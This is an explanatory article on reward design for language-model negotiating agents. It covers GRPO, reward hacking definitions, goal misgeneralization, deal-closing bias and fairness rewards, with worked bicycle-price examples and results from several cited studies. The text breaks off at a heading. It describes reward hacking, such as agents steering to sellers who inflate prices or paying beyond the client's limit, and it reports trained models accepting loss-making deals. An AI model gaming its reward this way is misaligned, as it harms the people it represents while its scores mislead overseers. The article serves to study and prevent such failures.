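# Reward design for negotiation and financial agents: how learned policies exploit it, why they are brittle, and how to check it before deployment

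## Rewards, bargains and intended outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher numbers. Reward design means choosing the rule that produces those numbers. Developers use this method for programs that bargain over prices on someone's behalf and for programs that trade securities or manage savings. A buyer wants a good purchase at a good price, and an investor wants growth without ruinous losses. These goals are hard to write down exactly, so the developer approximates them with a formula that a machine can evaluate many thousands of times. Training then improves the program's score on that formula, even where the formula differs from what the buyer or investor wants.

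### A buyer, a seller and forty dollars

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a used bicycle, and the seller, whose cost is $60, will accept no less than that cost. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $40 between them is the surplus. Any price from $60 to $100 leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale, and the price determines how they split the $40. At $75, the buyer gains $25 and the seller gains $15, so the buyer's surplus share is 62.5 percent and the seller's is 37.5 percent.

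*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions in a simulator where language models haggle over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Either side can quit, in which case both get zero. A party's outside option is what it gets by walking away (negotiation textbooks call the best one the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement). In real negotiations, the outside option is rarely zero. If a second buyer has already offered $80 for the bicycle, the seller has no reason to take less than $80 from the first, and the surplus left to divide shrinks to $20.

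Some negotiations have no surplus to divide. If the buyer's limit were $50, a sale at $55 would make the buyer pay $5 more than the bicycle was worth to them and leave the seller $5 short of cost. The right result in such a no-gains scenario is no deal. About 35 percent of the scenarios the simulator generates are like this. They complicate the most obvious measure of a negotiator, the deal rate, which is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate is good when a surplus exists, but every deal in a no-gains scenario breaks at least one party's limit.

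Even when a surplus exists, the deal rate measures only part of the result. A buyer who values a bicycle at $100 gains $20 in total by closing ten out of ten purchases at $98, but $180 by closing six out of ten at $70. When Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, deal rates were between 86 and 98 percent, but the models' shares of the surplus differed by as much as 50 percentage points.

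### How training turns a number into behaviour

The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An episode is one negotiation, from the opening offer to an agreement or an exit. When the episode ends, it is scored by the reward function, the rule that gives each outcome or step a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights so that the actions in high-scoring episodes become more likely and those in low-scoring episodes less likely, without anyone having to label which offers were good.

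A score of 0.5 means little until the algorithm has something to compare it with. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a long-established method, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO): let the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

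advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the bicycle buyer makes four attempts against the same seller, and the reward for each is the buyer's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. The four rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.28.

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deal at $70 | 0.75 | +0.375 | +1.34 |
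| 2 | Deal at $80 | 0.50 | +0.125 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Deal at $90 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 4 | No deal | 0 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

Training makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely. The third becomes less likely even though it left the buyer $10 better off than no purchase, because the other attempts did better on average. In the outcome-scored version that *DeepSeekMath* sets out, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a shrewd opening offer and a careless remark in the same winning negotiation are reinforced equally. The careless remark should appear about as often in losing attempts, so its effect should average out, but only over many episodes.

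Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small price difference into a large advantage. Suppose three attempts end at $80 and the fourth at $79. The rewards are nearly identical, so the standard deviation is tiny, and the $79 deal gets an advantage of about +1.7, more than the $70 deal got in the table. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

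The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PPO and GRPO as the most common methods of training language models on the outcomes of their answers, and *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still uses GRPO. The number of attempts in each group varies. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, while Bergemann and colleagues sampled eight per negotiation when they trained Qwen3, an open-weight model, to bargain against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They chose GRPO because the same tactics can earn very different sums depending on the item, the limits and the other party, and comparing attempts at the same negotiation removes much of that variation.

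### When the score and the wish come apart

The intended outcome is what the designer or the person represented wants, whether or not the reward measures it. A developer might reward the buying agent for the discount it gets off the asking price, and let it choose among sellers. One seller asks $100 for a bicycle and accepts $75. Another asks $180 for an identical bicycle and accepts $90. The second purchase scores higher, at 50 percent rather than 25 percent, but leaves the buyer $10 better off instead of $25. Training on this reward therefore steers the agent towards sellers who inflate their asking prices. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores higher on the written reward while doing worse by the intended outcome.

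Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as the discount and the buyer's gain do with the two sellers. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, though it still leaves out the kitchen.

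Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies considered include all those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable by this definition, so learning that a particular one is hackable is not very informative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same complaint, that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

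The formal definition lacks a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) supplies one by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Under this definition, the written reward must correlate with the intended outcome under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that reward does worse than the base policy on the intended outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic and the written reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which let traffic on the highway flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. When scored on total commute time, counted as a negative number, the trained policy got about −57,000, compared with about −2,300 for the human-like base policy.

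The discount reward has the same structure. Among ordinary sellers, a bigger discount usually means a bigger saving, but training leads the agent towards inflated asking prices, where this relationship fails. For a bargaining agent, the base policy could be the model before reinforcement learning or a competent human buyer. The choice matters because a trained agent may do better than the original model but worse than the human.

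Three other failures look like reward hacking from outside but need different remedies. The simplest is incompetence. An agent that forgets its own limit halfway through a negotiation, or phrases offers in a form the marketplace cannot read, does badly on both the written reward and the intended outcome. More training may fix incompetence, but it can make reward hacking worse, because the written reward keeps rising after the intended outcome has begun to decline.

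A reward can also measure the right thing but be hard to learn from. Surplus share may be what the buyer cares about, but if a model early in training fails to close a deal in any of its eight attempts, all eight score zero, every advantage is zero and the model does not improve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group with uniform scores contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its attempts were wrong. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats inefficient learning and misaligned behaviour as separate results of a poorly specified reward. The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Bergemann and colleagues add up to half a point for messages that contain a readable command and another half for commands that run, which gives the model something to learn from while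 successful negotiations are still rare. The drawback is that the written reward now includes things the buyer does not care about for their own sake.

In the last case, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the training environment is wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert who always did so. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. They also replaced the expert with a partner who visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent skilfully followed this partner despite repeated penalties. The reward was accurate throughout, but during training the agent had earned the same score for following its partner as for visiting the spheres in order.

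A buying agent could go wrong in the same way. If it is rewarded for its share of the surplus and trained against sellers who always ask double their cost, it may learn to offer slightly more than half of any asking price. Against a seller with a cost of $60 who asks $65, it then offers about $33 and loses the sale. The written reward falls along with the buyer's gain, so a developer who tracks it after deployment will notice the problem, whereas under reward hacking the reward looks excellent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces failures like the buyer's to a specification that fits several goals, and reward hacking to a specification that is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both problems.

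### Why a bargain is harder to score than a game

A program can check who won a board game or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used such checks to train its reasoning model, having observed that reward models, networks trained to imitate human judgement, are prone to hacking in large training runs. A program can read a price just as easily, but deciding which price deserves the higher score is difficult.

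Part of the difficulty is that the outcome depends on both parties. A $70 offer that closes the bicycle sale with one seller ends the talks with another, so a low score may reflect a poor offer or a stubborn counterpart. Averaging scores over many episodes helps only for the kinds of counterparts in those episodes.

Economic theory does not single out one correct division either. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived from a few general conditions a solution that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. For the bicycle, this gives a price of $80 and a gain of $20 each. In Rubinstein's (1982) *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, the parties take turns making offers. When each round of delay costs each side a fixed amount, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything, so a buyer in that position would pay $60. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions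 to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions and reached a different unique solution, although the two coincide on a plain split of $40 between people who care only about the money. A developer who rewards the buyer's share of the surplus treats $60 as the ideal price, while one who rewards an even split aims for $80. Either choice requires a view of what the buyer wants, including whether the buyer hopes to deal with this seller again.

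Reservation prices are also private. A simulator generates both sides' reservation prices, so it can compute surplus share exactly. After deployment, the buyer's side sees only its own reservation price and the sale price. A purchase at $95 looks the same whether the seller's reservation price was $60 or $94, so the buyer's side can't use surplus share, which guided training, to check the agent's work.

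Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when limits are private and the parties cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following: secure every worthwhile deal, give both sides reason to be truthful about their limits, force nobody into a loss, and work without an outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest models left some gains unrealized. In the bicycle example, a buyer with a limit of $100 who holds firm at $70 does well against a seller whose cost is $60 but loses the deal with a seller whose cost is $75, even though that deal would have produced $25 of surplus. A higher offer could save that deal, but the buyer would then pay more than necessary to sellers who would have accepted $70.

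Some negotiations fail because sensible bargaining carries a risk of ending without a deal, others because an agent correctly refuses when no deal would benefit both sides, and others because an agent makes a mistake. A reward that gives all of these outcomes zero can teach deal-closing bias, a tendency to reach agreement even when walking away would be better.

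## How the reward scores a failure to agree

Suppose the agent with the $100 limit often ends negotiations without a purchase, so the developer adds a $5 bonus to the reward for every completed deal. A purchase at price p now scores (100 − p) + 5, while walking away still scores zero, so buying scores higher at any price below $105. If the seller will not go under $104, the best policy for this reward pays $104 and leaves the buyer $4 worse off than if it had bought nothing. In general, when walking away scores zero and every deal earns a bonus c added to the agent's gain, the best policy accepts every deal with a gain greater than −c.

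The bonus also changes offers well inside the limit. Suppose the buyer can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer to a seller whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $100. An offer of p succeeds with probability (p − 40)/60. Without a bonus, the best offer is $70, which maximizes (100 − p)(p − 40). With the $5 bonus, it is $72.50, which maximizes (105 − p)(p − 40). The deal rate rises from 50 to 54 percent, and the buyer's average gain falls from $15.00 to $14.90. A $40 bonus would raise the offer to $90 and the deal rate to 83 percent, but cut the average gain to $8.33. A developer who tracked only the deal rate would mistake these changes for improvements.

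A bonus is only one way to make this mistake. Let w be the score for walking away and v what walking away is really worth to the buyer. The agent accepts when gain + c > w, and the buyer wants it to accept when gain > v, so the reward gives the right cutoff only if

w − c = v

A $5 penalty for failing to agree has the same effect on the agent's cutoff price as a $5 bonus for agreeing. Ignoring an outside option also acts as a bonus for agreeing. If a buyer's limit for a bicycle is $100 and another seller has already offered the same one at $80, walking away is worth $20, so a reward that scores it at zero has the effect of a $20 bonus. The Harvard Program on Negotiation advises people to accept a final offer that beats their reservation value. A person following that advice would lower their limit to $80 when the second seller appeared, but an agent with a $100 limit in its instructions would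 not.

### A loss that scores the same as a walk-away

Some rewards score a loss-making deal as zero instead of a negative number, so such a purchase at $500 scores the same as walking away. Adding a $5 bonus for reaching a deal raises the purchase's score to 5 and leaves walking away at zero, which removes the limit on the price the agent will pay.

When a deal is worth no more than walking away, negotiators normally walk away. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models, counts a deal as acceptable only if it is strictly better than each party's outside option, since a party that gains nothing may prefer to avoid the risk and effort. A prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) states that no deal earns a reward of 0, "which is still better than accepting a negative payoff". Prompts can tell a model to rank outcomes this way, but training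 may weaken the instruction's effect if the reward doesn't rank them the same way.

Bergemann and colleagues trained their agents with a reward that contains the tie:

reward = 0.5 × readable messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part runs from 0 to 1, so the maximum is 2.5. The consistency part loses half its value if the agent accepts a worse deal than one it rejected earlier, and the other half if it proposes terms worse than those the counterpart has already rejected. The surplus-share part is zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a loss. The scores below are for the $100 buyer and the $60 seller, assuming every message is readable and every command works.

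| What the buyer does | Buyer's gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $75 | $25 | 2.125 |
| Buys at $95 | $5 | 1.625 |
| Walks away | $0 | 1.5 |
| Buys at $105 | −$5 | 1.5 |
| Rejects $90, then buys at $95 | $5 | 1.375 |

The last row shows that the consistency part can also discourage agreement. A buyer that turned down $90 still gains $5 by accepting $95, but the reward gives this a lower score than leaving without a deal.

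Bergemann and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (8B and 14B) in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted against itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1, as both buyer and seller, in a reinforcement learning stage that used the reward above. Because GPT-4.1 was the only counterpart in that stage, the test also included o3-mini, an OpenAI model that the Qwen models had not faced in training. The untrained, imitation-trained and fully trained versions of each model played both roles against both counterparts in 400 scenarios with a surplus and 400 without, for a total of 19,200 negotiations.

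Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points in most cases, but usually made them close fewer deals. After reinforcement learning, surplus shares fell back to about where they started. The 14B seller closed 97 percent of worthwhile deals against GPT-4.1 before any training, 49 percent after imitation and 99 percent after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model to hold out for good terms and that reinforcement learning teaches it to close. They attribute this to the reward, under which closing can earn something, walking away earns nothing, and an irrational acceptance scores no lower than a rational exit.

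### Whether deal-closing explains the lost surplus

In scenarios with a surplus, this reward is less one-sided than it seems. The simulator sets every outside option to zero, so any deal within both limits is better for the agent's side than no deal, and the reward correctly ranks it higher. The reward is also higher for a better price, so an agent that closes more deals at worse prices raises its reward only if the extra deals make up for the worse prices.

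Multiplying the deal rate by the surplus share in completed deals gives the average share captured per negotiation, counting failures as zero. Bergemann and colleagues used the same product to rank the leading models. Apart from a few loss-making deals, the product is the average of the surplus-share part of the reward. Each cell below gives the deal rate, the surplus share and their product, in percent.

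| Model and counterpart | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, GPT-4.1 | 70.0 / 22.4 / 15.7 | 86.3 / 40.8 / 35.2 | 69.8 / 20.4 / 14.2 |
| 8B buyer, o3-mini | 66.8 / 11.2 / 7.4 | 79.3 / 36.1 / 28.6 | 69.5 / 11.6 / 8.1 |
| 8B seller, GPT-4.1 | 80.0 / 32.5 / 26.0 | 70.3 / 60.6 / 42.5 | 78.3 / 31.7 / 24.8 |
| 8B seller, o3-mini | 70.3 / 24.8 / 17.4 | 56.5 / 64.8 / 36.6 | 68.5 / 26.1 / 17.9 |
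| 14B buyer, GPT-4.1 | 97.3 / 23.3 / 22.7 | 71.8 / 44.8 / 32.1 | 95.5 / 22.0 / 21.0 |
| 14B buyer, o3-mini | 95.3 / 13.0 / 12.3 | 64.3 / 36.8 / 23.7 | 93.5 / 13.0 / 12.2 |
| 14B seller, GPT-4.1 | 97.3 / 39.4 / 38.3 | 49.3 / 58.0 / 28.6 | 99.0 / 40.2 / 39.8 |
| 14B seller, o3-mini | 94.5 / 33.2 / 31.4 | 41.0 / 61.0 / 25.0 | 95.5 / 37.8 / 36.1 |

The explanation fits the 14B seller. Imitation had made it so selective that it lost more than half the available deals, and reinforcement learning raised its average by getting it to accept lower prices. The seller was better off because the outside options were zero. In the other six rows, however, reinforcement learning lowered the average, even though the surplus-share part of the reward increases with it.

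The 8B buyer is the hardest case for the explanation. Against GPT-4.1, its surplus share halved and its deal rate also fell, from 86 to 70 percent. Closing more deals can't account for this, because it closed fewer. (The paper's text puts the untrained 8B buyer's deal rates at 53.5 and 57.0 percent, which conflicts with its full table. The increases the text reports after imitation match the table, so the table is probably right.)

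The other parts of the reward might explain some of the 0.21 points of surplus share that the 8B buyer lost per negotiation against GPT-4.1. The message, command and consistency parts add up to at most 1.5 points, so if the imitation-trained model was scoring below 86 percent of that maximum, improvements there could have outweighed the loss. The consistency part also rewards giving in early, because an agent that accepts the first offer has rejected nothing and cannot contradict itself. But a model that already closed 86 percent of its deals must have been writing mostly readable messages, which limits how much it could improve.

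The rule for long negotiations adds pressure to finish quickly. Training allowed 13,312 tokens per negotiation. The opening instructions take about 2,500 and each round about 1,100, so ten average rounds run slightly over the limit. A negotiation that exceeds it gets a total reward of zero, compared with 1.5 for an orderly exit. Bergemann and colleagues argue that these episodes hardly affect learning, partly because zero is close to the group's average reward. That may be true early in training, but the average is well above 1 once the commands work.

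GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so a single zero also changes the advantages of the other attempts. Suppose seven attempts each earn the full 1.5 points plus a surplus share, with shares running from 0.1 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The attempt with a share of 0.2 has an advantage of −1.0, so training makes it less likely. If an eighth attempt runs too long and scores zero, the advantage of that same poor deal rises to about +0.06, and training makes it slightly more likely. About 3.2 percent of negotiations ran too long at the start of training, and if these were spread evenly, roughly 23 percent of the eight-attempt groups contained at least one. Pressure to finish early could produce both hasty concessions and hasty exits, which fits the 8B buyer better than pressure to close a deal.

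Another possible explanation is that the optimization failed. After reinforcement learning, nearly every figure returned to within about two points of the untrained model's, which would be an odd coincidence if a new incentive had caused the change. Training also penalized drift from the imitation-trained model. This penalty was ten times stronger for the 8B model than for the 14B model, yet the 8B buyer lost more of what it had learned from imitation.

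The paper's account of the training runs supports the same conclusion. It reports that successful negotiations were rare in the first 20 steps and that agents broke their own limits more than 30 percent of the time before the rate fell below 5 percent. However, the imitation-trained models broke their limits in at most 1.25 percent of test negotiations. Either more random sampling made them look much worse during training, or the early updates damaged them, or the runs effectively started from a weaker model than the one tested. Testing the model every few steps from the start of reinforcement learning would distinguish these possibilities.

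The no-gains scenarios test the tie more directly. The 8B seller made almost all the loss-making deals, at the following rates:

| Counterpart | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the 6.5 percent rate, up from 4.0 percent before training, shows a bias toward closing deals that grows against an unfamiliar counterpart. The evidence that training left the seller worse than it began is weak, however. The rates amount to 26 and 16 deals in 400 scenarios, and a gap at least this large would appear about 11 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. Reinforcement learning did undo the restraint that imitation had taught the 8B seller. Its deals rose from 1 after imitation to 26 after reinforcement learning against o3-mini, and from 2 to 16 against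 GPT-4.1, increases far too large for chance.

The tie in the reward could have caused this, but so could a general return to the untrained model's behaviour. It did not affect every model, since the 14B seller made loss-making deals in at most 0.25 percent of no-gains scenarios at every stage. Models without this training can also make such deals. GPT-4.1, selling to OpenAI's o3, accepted a loss in 11.5 percent of no-gains negotiations.

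Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals that break the agent's limit, and a training schedule that teaches the agent to respect its limit before rewarding surplus. Scoring a loss at its true negative value would also break the tie. Either change should reduce loss-making deals, but neither would necessarily recover the surplus the agents lost within their limits.

### Penalizing poor deals

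Many negotiations have no price limit, so an agent can accept a worthless deal without breaking one. In Deal or No Deal, a standard research task, two players divide some books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for the items. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes an untrained model for which each hat and ball was worth 5 points and the books were worth nothing. When its counterpart resisted, the model accepted a single book, which was worth no more to it than walking away.

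In that work, reinforcement learning with PPO made the agent more selective about concessions and less likely to end without a deal. Failures to agree on Deal or No Deal fell from 4.5 percent with imitation training to 0.5 percent with PPO, so a rising deal rate is not by itself a sign of bias. Episodes with zero reward fell less, from 4.7 to 2.5 percent. If every failure to agree counts as a zero, deals worth nothing rose from 0.2 to 2.0 percent of episodes.

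*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous submission to EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, proposes a reward that puts poor deals below no deal. For tasks with several items, it measures a deal by the fraction of the agent's maximum possible value that the deal secures:

- a deal worth at least 0.4 of the maximum earns that fraction
- a deal worth less than 0.4 earns −0.5
- no deal earns 0

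The experiment trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. One used this threshold reward, and the other used a surplus reward that gave every deal a reward equal to its fraction, however small. Both trained against a frozen copy of the original model on Deal or No Deal, two price tasks, and CaSiNo, in which two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. The price tasks had no threshold in either run. The results below come from 100 negotiations per task against the frozen copy. Each cell gives the deal rate, the average fraction in completed deals and their product. The job interview task did not appear in training.

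| Task | Untrained | Surplus reward | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 59% / 0.67 / 0.40 | 90% / 0.55 / 0.50 | 78% / 0.70 / 0.55 |
| CaSiNo | 61% / 0.52 / 0.32 | 78% / 0.58 / 0.45 | 76% / 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Amazon prices | 71% / −0.56 / −0.40 | 75% / 0.47 / 0.35 | 79% / 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Craigslist prices | 63% / −0.02 / −0.01 | 89% / 0.60 / 0.53 | 87% / 0.65 / 0.57 |
| Job interview | 57% / 0.71 / 0.40 | 91% / 0.63 / 0.57 | 83% / 0.70 / 0.58 |

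Deal or No Deal shows the tendency to close deals more clearly than the Qwen3 results of Bergemann and colleagues. Under the surplus reward, the agent closed many more deals than the untrained model, but the average deal was worse. Whether this is a bias depends on what a failed negotiation is worth. If it is worth nothing, the surplus agent did better than the untrained model, averaging 0.50 rather than 0.40. The threshold agent averaged 0.55, but 100 negotiations are too few to distinguish that from 0.50 with confidence. The difference in deal rates, 90 against 78 percent, is less likely to be due to chance.

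The threshold brought no improvement on CaSiNo, probably because few deals there are bad enough to trigger the penalty. Each camper values the three goods at 5, 4 and 3 points a package, so every package is worth something, and a roughly even split easily passes 0.4 of the 36-point maximum. Only about 2 of the threshold agent's 76 deals fell below that level. In Deal or No Deal, an item can be worth nothing, so an agent can much more easily accept a worthless share.

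A sample CaSiNo negotiation shows the behaviour the penalty is meant to prevent. The surplus agent gave up all the firewood and settled for 11 of 36 points, and its private reasoning included "Better to accept a slightly worse deal than risk nothing". That was correct under its reward, because the deal scored 0.31 and no deal would have scored zero. Under the threshold reward, the same deal would have incurred a penalty of 0.5.

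The largest gain came from the Amazon price task, where the reward formula was the same for both agents. The two price tasks account for almost two-thirds of the threshold agent's lead in the average fraction across the five tasks. *The Art of Saying No* suggests that tolerance for walking away, learned on the item tasks, carried over to prices. The threshold agent's opening offers did become more aggressive, at about 30 percent of its budget during training compared with 45 percent for the surplus agent. However, each reward had only one training run, and two runs with the same reward can also diverge. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The paper proposes training on the item tasks alone and then testing on prices, which would show whether the tolerance carries over. Against GPT-5.4, the difference on the Amazon task almost disappeared,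 with fractions of 0.01 for the threshold agent and −0.02 for the surplus agent.

The paper's reason for leaving prices without a threshold is also doubtful. It says that every completed price deal has a positive surplus because the simulator stops sellers from selling below cost. But that rule doesn't stop buyers from exceeding their budgets. In one of the paper's examples, an untrained buyer with a budget of $3,150 pays $4,250 for a used Volvo and gets a fraction of −1.22. The price reward protects the buyer because it passes negative fractions on to the agent, down to a minimum of −1, and so already ranked a loss below a walk-away. The reward of Bergemann and colleagues lacks that ordering.

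### One threshold and many outside options

A threshold of 0.4 is a crude substitute for an outside option. Suppose a Deal or No Deal game has three hats, and both players value only the hats. One player must get at most one hat, a third of the maximum, so if both followed the threshold rule they could not agree on any split. In a game with two hats and two balls, where one player values only hats and the other only balls, both can get everything they want, yet a split of one hat and one ball each would still meet the threshold while giving each player only half the maximum.

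The threshold causes a similar problem with prices. If a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and the seller values it at $60, a threshold of 0.4 would penalize every purchase above $84, including one at $90 that leaves the buyer $10 better off. The penalty would be right if the buyer could get the bicycle elsewhere for $84, but not if this were the only one for sale. *The Art of Saying No* acknowledges that real outside options are private, depend on context and change during a negotiation, and suggests adapting the threshold to the items or the opponent.

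Even with a threshold set at exactly the right level, an agent can still offer too much. In the earlier example of a single offer to a seller whose cost is between $40 and $100, if another seller will supply the same bicycle for $80, walking away is worth $20. A threshold reward that penalizes gains below $20 but scores no deal at zero stops the agent from paying more than $80. The offer that maximizes this reward is still $70, however, because the reward ignores the $20 the buyer can gain from the other seller. If the reward scored no deal at $20, the best offer would be $60. The first seller would accept less often, but the buyer could then go to the other seller, and the average gain would rise from $25.00 to $26.67.

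The value assigned to the outside option can also change which trained agent looks better. On CaSiNo against GPT-5.4, the threshold agent closed 77 percent of deals and earned an average of 0.57 of the maximum in those deals, while the surplus agent closed 96 percent and earned 0.50. If failure is worth nothing, the surplus agent averages 0.48 per negotiation and the threshold agent 0.44. The threshold agent scores higher only if walking away is worth more than about 0.22 of the maximum.

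An agent benefits from an outside option only if it leaves the negotiation to take it. The threshold agent learned to refuse poor deals but seldom left. Against GPT-5.4 it walked away in at most 4 percent of negotiations, and its other failures to agree were mostly loops in which it kept proposing the same terms. Loops and exits both score zero in a simulator, but a buyer with a second seller waiting could lose that seller's offer while the agent loops.

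*The Art of Saying No* trained its agent only with a threshold of 0.4. To check how much that choice mattered, it applied thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to deals the trained agent had already made. As the threshold rose, the quality of the deals rose smoothly and their number fell. It took this as evidence that the agent's skill did not depend on the threshold. But the result was guaranteed, because raising a filter always discards more deals and never lowers the average of those that remain. An agent trained with a threshold of 0.6 might negotiate better deals or end up in more loops.

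A simulator can avoid a universal threshold by giving each scenario its own outside option. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train negotiators for markets where a seller who fails to agree with one buyer may be able to sell to another. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) includes a hiring exercise in which the employer has a second candidate who will accept an offer worth 4,500 points, and the agent can end the talks and take those points. A reward for this exercise could score each agreement by its points and each exit at 4,500, with no threshold or bonus. However, the prompt ends with an instruction to maximize points "while achieving a signed offer", which gives the agent a reason to sign even when the other candidate is worth more.

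## Rewards that count fairness and the other party's gain

The rewards described so far score an agent on what its own side gets. Some clients want more than that. A shop may want its suppliers to stay in business, and a bicycle buyer may feel uncomfortable taking the whole $40 surplus. Even a buyer who cares only about money may do better with an agent that leaves the seller something, because a seller who gets nothing has little reason to stay. Developers have four main designs to choose from:

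- own gain, such as the buyer's limit minus the price
- joint gain, the sum of what both sides gain
- own gain minus a penalty for inequality between the two sides
- a judged score, which a person or a model gives after reading the outcome or the conversation

### Penalizing an unequal split

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for people who care how their own gain compares with someone else's. If party i gains xᵢ and party j gains xⱼ, the value of the outcome to party i is

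Uᵢ = xᵢ − a × max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) − b × max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ)

The weight a, often called envy, applies when party i is behind, and the weight b, often called guilt, applies when party i is ahead. Guilt is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than envy. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, used this formula directly as a reward. If both weights are zero, the reward is party i's own gain.

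Suppose an agent divides $10 and the other party has to accept the result. If the agent keeps s dollars, where s is at least 5, the formula simplifies to 10b + (1 − 2b)s. Each extra dollar it keeps changes the score by 1 − 2b, which is positive when guilt is below 0.5 and negative when it is above 0.5.

| Agent keeps | Score, guilt 0.4 | Score, guilt 0.5 | Score, guilt 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
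| $7 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| $10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The agent keeps all $10 with a guilt weight of 0.4 and splits the money evenly with a weight of 0.6. No guilt weight makes keeping $7 the single best choice, even if the client would consider that fair. Near 0.5, a small error in the weight reverses the behaviour, so a developer who sets it at 0.49 instead of 0.51 gets an agent that keeps everything. The scores for the two splits differ by only 0.1 at a weight of 0.49, but GRPO's scaling can make this difference count as much as a large one.

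The jump is smaller if the other party can refuse. A counterpart with an envy weight of 0.75 would reject anything under $3, because a smaller share would be worth less to it than no deal. The agent with a guilt weight of 0.4 would then keep $7, and raising the weight to 0.6 would reduce its share to $5. The designer can also multiply the two gains, as in Nash's solution, instead of subtracting a penalty. If the reward is the agent's gain to the power w times the other party's gain to the power 1 − w, the best split gives the agent 10w dollars, so raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the agent's share by 20 cents.

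For their "fair" agents, Chawla and colleagues set both weights to 0.75. Here is how that reward would score purchases by the $100 buyer from the $60 seller, alongside own gain and joint gain:

| Price | Own gain | Joint gain | Own gain minus inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| $70 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| $80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| $90 | 10 | 40 | −5 |
| $130 | −30 | 40 | −105 |

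Under the inequality penalty, the buyer gets its highest reward at $80 and prefers no deal to paying more than $88. At $90 it would give up a $10 gain because the seller would gain $30. Some people would also refuse, but a client who just needs a bicycle would accept the price.

The penalty can also favour an outcome that is worse for both sides. In a sample negotiation from Chawla and colleagues, an agent earned 7 points and its human partner earned 10. The fair reward gives the agent 4.75 for that result, but 5 for a deal in which each side earns 5 points.

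### Joint gain and exaggerated values

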